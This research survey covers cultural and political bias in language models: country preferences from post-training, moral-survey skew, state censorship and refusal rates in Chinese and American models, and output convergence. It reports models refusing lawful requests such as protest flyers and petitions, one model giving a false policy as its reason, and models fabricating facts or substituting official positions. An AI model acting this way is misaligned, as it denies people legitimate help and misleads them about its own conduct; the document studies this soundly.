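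Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that six of the eight models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, but their counts show five. GPT-4o-mini and Command R mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini mentioned each 1,493 times.

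"Obsessed" is a strong word for the overall result. Mentions of Japan amount to about 5% of all answers when questions in Japanese are excluded, compared with about 4% for the United States when questions in English are excluded. The word better fits the eight models' 10,560 answers in English, where Japan came up 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. Japan was mentioned almost as often as all the countries where English is official, which together came up in 3,223 answers.

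This is compatible with the finding by Mor-Lan and colleagues that models often give American answers to questions that don't name a country. A user who asks for the emergency phone number wants the one for their own country, so an American answer suggests that the model has assumed they live in the United States. A model that can describe dances from any country is picking an example, and it could often pick Japan even if it assumes that its users are American. Mentioning Japan also doesn't show that the model has Japanese values.

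The amount of pretraining text in a language seems to affect which countries models mention. Models mentioned a larger number of countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). In Assamese, 83% of answers were about countries where the language is official, compared with 31% in English. The shortage of Assamese text may limit what a model can write in Assamese about other countries, though local examples might also suit Assamese speakers well.

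### What post-training changed

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions to find out when the preference for Japan arises. For this comparison they used a different set of eight models, from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, and only the English questions. The averages below are per model, out of 1,320 questions. The last two rows divide the mentions by the number of questions answered.

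| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Questions left unanswered | 243 | 13 |
| Japan, relative to questions answered | 14% | 26% |
| United States, relative to questions answered | 28% | 26% |

After post-training, mentions of Japan more than doubled on average and rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States also rose on average, but in only four models. Post-trained models answered far more questions, so the United States' share of answers fell slightly. Post-training seems to have created much of the preference for Japan, while the preference for the United States was already in the base models.

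The base models' lower answer rate is partly due to the method. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so the researchers first showed it sample questions and answers, including two about named countries. If it repeated one of those countries, they counted the question as unanswered. Three post-trained models tested with the same format still mentioned Japan and the United States often, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole difference between base and post-trained models.

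The results don't fit the researchers' broader conclusion that post-training pushes models from different countries toward mentioning the same places. In all three of Alibaba's Qwen models, mentions of the United States fell and mentions of China rose sharply, from 32 to 310 in the smallest model. In the five models from Western companies, mentions of China fell. Both this clear difference by country of origin and a shared rise in mentions of Japan appeared in post-training.

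After post-training, the average number of different countries mentioned also rose from 116 to 149. But mentions became less evenly distributed in seven of the eight models, so a user would more often get one of the same few countries. Counting countries alone would have made the post-trained models look more diverse.

OLMo, a family of models from the American non-profit Ai2, allows a more precise comparison because Ai2 releases the base models, the versions after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the final models. The table shows how often each version mentioned Japan and the United States.

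| Model | Japan: base | Japan: fine-tuned | Japan: final | US: base | US: fine-tuned | US: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning in every case. OLMo 2 7B moved mainly toward the United States, while both OLMo 3 models, which share a base model, moved mainly toward Japan. Later training had mixed effects, and reduced the combined mentions of the two countries only in OLMo 2 32B.

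These results make the example answers the likely source, but the researchers didn't examine the examples themselves. The people or models who write them might choose Japan because it is well known and rarely controversial. In the main test, Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history, which is consistent with that guess but far from proof.

Post-training can have this effect without adding information. The base models already contained enough information about Japan to mention it, and fine-tuning made them do so more often. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on immigration suggests that opinions can change in a similar way, since fine-tuning the same base model on two different datasets produced different stances.

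### Does training for harmlessness favour one morality?

Developers also write norms for how an assistant should behave and reward answers that follow them. One of the main norms is to avoid harm. Haslett and colleagues suspect that this norm helps explain why both Chinese and American models answer moral surveys more like Americans, even though avoiding harm sounds culturally neutral.

American respondents, unlike Chinese respondents, ranked care for others first on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. If training repeatedly rewards a model for treating harm as the deciding consideration, the model may learn to rank care above loyalty, authority and purity. Its ranking would then resemble the American one, even if its developer never intended to teach American values.

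The survey results give this some support, but the statements about care accounted for only about a third of the models' skew toward Americans.

The argument also fits some of the World Values Survey results. Corporal punishment hurts someone, and models were closer to Americans in finding it hard to justify. Homosexuality and casual sex between consenting adults are easier to justify for someone who judges actions mainly by harm than for someone who also gives weight to purity or tradition. The argument fits less well for claiming government benefits illicitly, which Americans found less justifiable than Chinese respondents did, although it doesn't obviously hurt any particular person. Rules about honesty or obeying the law would explain that answer better.

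Moreover, harmlessness training mostly concerns the assistant's own conduct, such as refusing to help someone make a weapon, whereas the questionnaire measures how important care is in moral judgement generally. A model could learn to refuse dangerous requests without changing its view of divorce or filial duty. Researchers can test whether training on conduct affects moral judgement, but the surveys of finished models don't test this.

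The similarity between Chinese and American models doesn't show where the bias arises either. Developers in both countries want safe assistants, and Ma and colleagues found that models from both rank safety near the top of their values. The models could share a skew because their developers share this goal, or because they were pretrained on the same English web pages.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model to be helpful and another to be helpful and harmless, then give both the same moral surveys in Chinese and English. If the second copy's answers were closer to Americans' than the first copy's were, that would support the argument. Varying who writes the norms would also help, because a Chinese and an American team might both ask for harmlessness but disagree about whether public embarrassment, disrespect to a parent or blasphemy counts as harm.

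### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation could pass on values along with skills. In this process, a company sends a large number of requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. If a request is about whether to take a job far from ageing parents, the stronger model may discuss the user's career first and the parents later. The new model learns that order of priorities as well as the clear writing, even if the company wanted only the writing.

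Distillation can also happen without a deliberate campaign. Many public training datasets contain answers from American models, and so do web pages. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI models wrote the answers in both datasets that changed Llama's stance on immigration. This is fairly direct evidence that one company's model can influence the opinions another company's model expresses.

But the two datasets moved Llama in different directions, so a student model's values depend on which version of the teacher wrote the answers and what people asked it, as well as on which company made the teacher.

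OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models without permission. Haslett and colleagues included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot in their survey.

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

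These accusations are about capability. Even if they are entirely correct, they don't show that distillation gave Chinese models their American-leaning moral answers. The distilled material might have been mostly code and mathematics, which probably carries less moral content than personal advice. Shared English text and similar post-training goals could produce the same survey results without any distillation.

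Any copying of values must also have been selective, because Chinese models still differ from American ones on political issues, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is strongly favourable to the Chinese government even in English. Distillation could produce this pattern if a company took most of its examples from an American model and then trained its own model separately on sensitive political subjects, partly to comply with Chinese content rules. The company's model would then be more likely to keep the American model's answers on subjects that neither regulators nor developers had reason to correct, such as casual sex or divorce.

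## When is a viewpoint suppressed rather than under-represented?

A viewpoint is under-represented when it rarely appears in a model's answers, whatever the reason, and suppressed when someone acted to keep it out. Users often can't tell which has happened. For example, DeepSeek's favourable answers about the Chinese government could come from state media in its training text, from deliberate tuning by its developer, or from both.

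### Five ways a view can go missing

| Step | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The view appears in a few answers out of many | Of 100 answers about taking a job far from ageing parents, four start from the duty to the parents |
| Framed unfavourably | The view appears, but only in its opponents' terms | An answer about Taiwan's independence movement calls its members "separatists" and never gives their reasons |
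| Omitted | The answer leaves out something central to the question | An account of internet control in China never mentions the Great Firewall |
| Refused | The model declines to answer | Claude Sonnet 4 won't write a protest flyer criticising Xi Jinping |
| Replaced by a falsehood | The answer says something untrue instead | A Chinese model describes Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist |

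The first two examples are hypothetical, and the rest come from published tests. The steps show how much of the viewpoint survives in the answer, not how much harm the loss does. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing and look elsewhere, but an omission gives them no such sign.

Omissions are also harder to count. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers explicit refusals on politically sensitive subjects ("hard" censorship) but not "soft" forms such as selective framing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measures omission by comparing how different models describe the same politicians. For 9% of 310 political figures, GPT-4o left out a crime that 80% of the models mentioned. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and the Russian YandexGPT tended to omit more, but they also gave shorter answers, which may explain part of the difference.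 The method can't detect anything that most models leave out.

### What evidence the word needs

Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that companies carry out because a government requires them to. By that definition, even a very high refusal rate doesn't prove censorship, because a company might have chosen the restriction itself.

A law with penalties shows that a company was under compulsion, but not that the law caused a particular answer. Selective behaviour is better evidence about the answer. If a model declines to write a protest flyer only when it criticises certain governments, it is treating those governments differently, whereas declining all protest flyers may reflect general caution. It also helps to know whether the model has the missing information. A model that learned nothing about a dissident may invent a biography even if nobody intended to suppress the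 facts.

The most direct evidence of suppression is a filter outside the model, because such a filter doesn't arise by accident from training text. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts for various political claims. When the claims were factual but critical of China, the service run by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 requests.

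Evidence from inside a model is harder to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature, roughly a recurring pattern of activity, linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. This suggests that the lean toward these positions is part of the models themselves, but such a feature could form from ordinary training text or from deliberate tuning.

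### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models with 145 questions on topics most likely to be censored. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers asked each model all the questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, from which they obtained fewer than 100.

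When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' rates ranged from 0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Other answers failed to convey the key facts, and Pan and Xu found three patterns among them. In refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point, as in the answer about internet control. In fabrication, the model makes something up, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese expert in nuclear weapons technology.

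These completely inaccurate answers separate the two groups much less clearly than refusals do. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. The automatic scoring matched human judgements of accuracy only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little. The refusal count is more reliable, with over 90% agreement, but it included any short answer with a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know", so some of these may have been honest admissions of ignorance.

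### Explanations other than censorship

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to government orders. Their training text could lack the information, their users could want different things, or their developers could have less money and computing power.

Pan and Xu first compared the same models' answers in Chinese and English. If the gap came only from Chinese-language text, it should mostly disappear in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. (Ernie Bot answered only in Chinese.) This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can filter English training text too, and a model that learns to refuse in one language may also refuse in another.

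Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less-sensitive questions from the same set, on subjects that the government lets people discuss or on which it promotes its own account. The subjects include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, the Great Chinese Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers chose the questions by their own judgement, then checked that information was available on Baidu's censored search engine. Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and their answers were about as long as those of every American model except GPT-4o.

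A general lack of money or skill would also have affected the less-sensitive answers, so this is good evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training text, because a Chinese developer can easily find text on a subject that Baidu covers. Censorship causes many of those gaps, but deleting web pages over decades is different from ordering a developer to restrict a model.

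ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, possibly because it was based on a version from before China's rules on generative AI took effect. Its academic origins could explain the difference equally well.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study is observational and can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. All the questions concern China, so the American models' low refusal rates don't show how open those models are about subjects that are sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were tested in 2025, and the other seven models date from 2023.

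### What newer Chinese models refuse

A stronger test changes one detail of a request and keeps the rest the same. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) set each of 72 political requests in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. All the requests were for lawful, non-violent activity. The study tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in English. The table shows how often they refused.

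| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave practical help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain a 62-point difference between otherwise identical requests.

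The refusals also follow a pattern that researchers have found on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

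But the models were less selective than this pattern implies, since they refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. They could apparently tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models recognised 95% of these requests as non-mobilising. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify requests.

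In Chinese, the models often deflected without openly refusing, for instance by giving heavily qualified help. Such deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

Total refusals are less informative than these controlled comparisons. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political ones, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

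Quelle and colleagues also found large differences among Chinese models. They compared posts about 50 harmless political facts with posts about 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the military's violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The percentages are the share of responses that kept the claim largely intact.

| Model | Harmless claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
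| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed a smaller drop than OpenAI's model. In Kimi's 24%, requests that Moonshot's filter blocked count as failures. They account for 27.5 percentage points of its 76% failure rate, so most failures came from the model's own responses.

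### When official positions replace the answer

Restrictions intended for questions about China can also affect answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

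In English, the test flagged 551 answers, fewer than one in ten, in which material about China displaced much or all of the answer. But on the ten most affected topics, the rate averaged 24% in English and 59% in Chinese. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Chinese, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English, so GLM 5.2's good result in their test may not hold in Chinese.

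Kimi's answer about Australia doesn't fit neatly on the five-step scale. It replaces Australia's view with an official Chinese position, without necessarily saying anything false. A user who wanted to know what Australians think still doesn't find out.

CEIAS's test is less controlled than Liu and colleagues' experiment. CEIAS asked each question once per language, used Claude to score the answers, and sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passed them to companies that may have added their own instructions. The results are better evidence of what some users receive than of what is built into the models.

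The clearest pattern is in answers about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models it tested failed a ten-point benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, with Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scoring zero in both Chinese and English. R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to convey the One China principle accurately. This suggests suppression, but a model's account of its reasoning isn't reliable evidence of what caused its answer. The benchmark also treats a disputed political question as having correct answers, so a low score can mean disagreement as well as suppression.

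### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans discrimination, obscenity and false information, so its scope is broader than politics.

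Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required an assessment from every provider of a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 2 of the final version exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The final version is therefore narrower than Pan and Xu describe, since they write that it requires approval for all Chinese models before release.

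When providers find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining it), and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand explanations of the training data and the rules for labelling it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Article 20 also allows the authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

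The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has set more detailed requirements since 1 November 2025. At least 90% of sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. Developers must filter all training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which must follow the standard, are among the organisations that helped draft it.

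The standard also limits refusals. A model must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, but it must answer all others. According to CEIAS, a company seeking approval submits a 2,000-question test set, and its model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The companies probably write those questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many reasonable questions about politics. A developer also risks more from one forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal, which may be why models refuse criticism that human censors would have tolerated.

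The Measures remain in force, despite the word "interim" in their title, and regulators enforce them. Pan and Xu cite a 2025 government campaign after which the authorities reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025.

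Chinese models are subject to written rules with penalties, there is evidence that the rules are enforced, and the models' behaviour changes when a request concerns China. Together these facts make a strong case that suppression accounts for much of the difference. They don't show what caused any particular refusal, because no researcher has compared a model built under the rules with an otherwise identical one built without them.

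### American models and authoritarian leaders

American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern at lower rates, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. The "foreign" settings included Washington and Atlanta, so the models weren't protecting their own government.

In August 2026, the press reported that American models avoid criticising authoritarian leaders, drawing on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board had asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or don't enforce them. The Board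 sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

The average refusal rates of 34% and 14% conceal large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Restrictive places | Freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
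| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in reply to one user that it couldn't produce content that broke Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

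These refusals seem to reflect concern for protesters' safety more than sympathy for authoritarian governments. When Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether users should support the authorities in restrictive countries, it always said no, often citing human rights. Yet it also said that there were no good reasons to protest against many of those same authorities. Across all ten models, 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive countries mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% for freer places, where protesting is less dangerous.

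Taiwan doesn't fit the Board's legal explanation, because it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places but doesn't enforce such laws. Models may have learned to be careful about places that people often describe as sensitive, whatever the speech laws there. The two explanations are hard to separate with only ten places in the sample.

The Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be training text, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. As Osmonbekov points out, the study doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. There is evidence that some American models refuse selectively, but not that a government compelled the refusals.

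### What developers' own policies explain

Some refusals do look like the result of general company rules, which most of the models applied to both groups of governments in much the same way. The models refused 94% of requests to justify or satirise violence against authorities in the freer places and 92% in the restrictive ones. They declined to give political opinions 41% of the time in both groups. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing requests about violence more often when they concerned restrictive countries.

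Companies also differ in what they want from a model. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, while xAI says it aims to maximise users' control. This fits the Board's results, in which Claude models often declined to give political opinions and Grok almost never did. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic reports a score of 94% on its own test of even-handedness. But a model could treat both sides of an American dispute fairly and still treat Trump and Xi differently.

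Some refusals cited a policy that the model's own behaviour contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4's stated reason was that it didn't make protest flyers about any world leader, but it then made them about several. The Board found no sign that such a policy existed. Models' explanations of their own refusals are therefore poor evidence of company policy.

Most of the developers in the study, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tell customers not to break local laws. A model trained to follow that rule might wrongly apply Thai law to someone in Australia. This could explain some refusals, but nobody outside the companies can check it without knowing more about how they trained the models.

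### The US order on "woke AI"

The American government has also tried to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

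The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Its neutrality principle is not entirely neutral, because it names one side of a political dispute as the problem. A developer that wanted a government contract could respond by removing views associated with that side, even if the order doesn't explicitly require this.

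The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must include the two principles in contracts and obtain documents such as a model's usage policy. Developers can partly satisfy the rules through disclosure and don't have to reveal the model's internal settings. If an agency ends a contract because a developer failed to comply, the developer may have to pay for removing the system.

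The order applies only to federal purchases. A company can ignore it and keep selling to the public, whereas a Chinese provider that ignores the Interim Measures can lose permission to operate. But a company may find it cheaper to maintain one model than separate government and public versions, so a purchasing rule could still affect the model the public uses. To find out, researchers would need to compare models from before and after the order and account for other changes to their training. The Oversight Board ran its tests in the month of the agencies' deadline, but a single round of tests can't show whether the order changed anything.

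### Company rules and state orders

Company moderation and state censorship arguably differ in kind. A company can't imprison its critics, and users who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. In March 2026, a user who couldn't get a flyer about Xi from Claude could have got one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. China's rules apply to all public services that could shape opinion, and the government can block foreign alternatives, so switching to another legal service may not help. A state that bans criticism of itself is also protecting its own power, while a company may be trying to prevent violence or avoid embarrassment.

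One argument for treating suppression and under-representation alike is that they affect the user in the same way. If a model won't write a flyer for a protester in Brisbane, the protester is in the same position whether a law, a company rule or an accident of training caused the refusal. The Oversight Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy" and argues that it can harm users' rights even if nobody intended it. Companies that build apps on these models may also pass on restrictions they don't know about.

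Pan and Xu point out that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they may accept a false or incomplete answer. Someone who already knows about Tiananmen, by contrast, may ask about it just to test the model. DeepSeek even refused the researchers' ordinary request for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

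Both arguments are sound, but one is about the cause of a restriction and the other is about what the user loses. The cause determines who is responsible and what could fix the problem, because a company can change its own policy but can't repeal a law. The user's loss depends on what other sources and models are available. "Suppression" is the right word only when there is evidence that someone intended or required the restriction, but an unintended restriction can do as much damage.

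Better disclosure would make the causes easier to identify. The Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive, as some social media companies already do, and to tell users when a law or a company policy has led to a refusal.

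## Are different models converging on the same answers?

Different models give more similar answers to open-ended requests than people do, at least in the one large comparison that includes people. It is less clear whether models are growing more alike, because the trend depends on whether researchers compare the overall meaning of answers, their sentences or the separate claims in them. Similarity matters to anyone whom one model refuses or misleads, because a second model helps only if it answers differently.

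### Fifty answers from every model

Many requests, such as for a metaphor about time or a blurb for an invented religion, have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 such requests that people had sent to chatbots. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 of these requests from each of a range of models. They measured how similar the answers were by the cosine between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

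When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model, which is also Chinese. The small difference suggests that national origin had little influence on these answers. But most of the requests were everyday ones, and origin has its largest effects on political subjects.

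To find nearly interchangeable answers, the researchers also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Jiang and colleagues named this combination of repetition within each model and similarity between models the "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

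### How similar should two answers be?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a language, a topic and often a length.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They used answers shared by the original researchers to measure how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief stealing hours. They grouped the answers by idea, once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model read the text.

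| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | | 28–44% |

Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, yet between a fifth and a third of the pairs of answers with different ideas pass it. If the lower figures in the table belong together, and the higher figures do too, pairs in general pass the threshold only about 1.4 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also give a ratio of between two and three, using a figure of 61.2% from the original study. That figure describes repeated answers from the same model, so the smaller ratio is the better guide to similarity between models.

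The harder standard may be slightly too strict. It is based entirely on answers from models, so any style they share, such as a similar tone and layout, counts as normal. But a shared style is part of what people mean when they complain that chatbots all sound alike. Measuring how much of the 0.7 comes from the request itself would require answers written by people.

The count of eight models per cluster has a similar problem. The original study gives one reference point, a count of 1 if models never overlap. At the other extreme, suppose the 50 most similar answers were a random draw from the pool. Each answer would have a 96% chance of not coming from a given model, so the expected number of models would be

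25 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) ≈ 25 × 0.87 ≈ 22.

Eight lies between 1 and 22, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers with varied ideas.

### One river and many smaller streams

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model list what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared it to a river. The next most common comparison was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons, but 66 of these came only from one model that tended to reply with long lists.

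The original description of two main clusters was therefore wrong. But nine in ten answers still used the same image, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the answers are diverse. They do point out that time was an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because on both measures of repetition within a model, it was the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

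People might also choose the river nine times in ten, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The critics tried to find out by paying people to write answers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues posted a new version of *Artificial Hivemind* on 6 October 2026, a week after the critique appeared. They originally wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", but now call the weaver cluster secondary. The change softens their description of this example more than their conclusion, as they still describe a "pronounced" hivemind effect and "strikingly similar outputs" from different models.

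Much of the evidence for repetition within a model holds up despite the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most newer than those tested originally, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. This agrees with the original finding that the figure is typically above 0.8. They object to treating this similarity as proof that the ideas are the same.

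### Can a better prompt fix it?

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because min-p, a method of choosing words that is supposed to add variety, had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and that the human ratings collected by min-p's own inventors show no gain in diversity. The original study also didn't test any changes to training, so it couldn't show that they would help.

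The critics then reworded the request. They asked the 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with instructions such as to avoid clichés or to write as a poet known for startling images. Every rewording increased diversity on most of their measures. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective rewordings.

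This is good evidence that users and app makers can reduce repetition, but weaker evidence that they can make models differ from one another. The gains were smallest for diversity between models, where one of the three measures showed no consistent gain. The estimated number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, while the share of answers that the language model couldn't classify about doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

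### Do people differ more than models?

A study with human answers appeared the following month. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chatbots. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each request 50 times. These are the average similarities:

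| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the middle and bottom rows, because each row compares answers from separate sources. Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the average pair of people, and the other eight all involved very small models that often wrote incoherently outside English. Switching models lowers similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, so it adds some variety, but less than asking another person would.

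Part of the 0.093 gap may come from the length of the answers rather than their ideas. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and longer answers have more room for the same standard points. Davey and colleagues found that their result for repetition within a model held when they used only the first 500 characters of each answer and when they used other measures of similarity, but they didn't run these checks on the comparison between models. There were also only about three human answers per request. On the other hand, the volunteers were writing for a chatbot dataset, which may have made their answers more uniform than people's ordinary writing.

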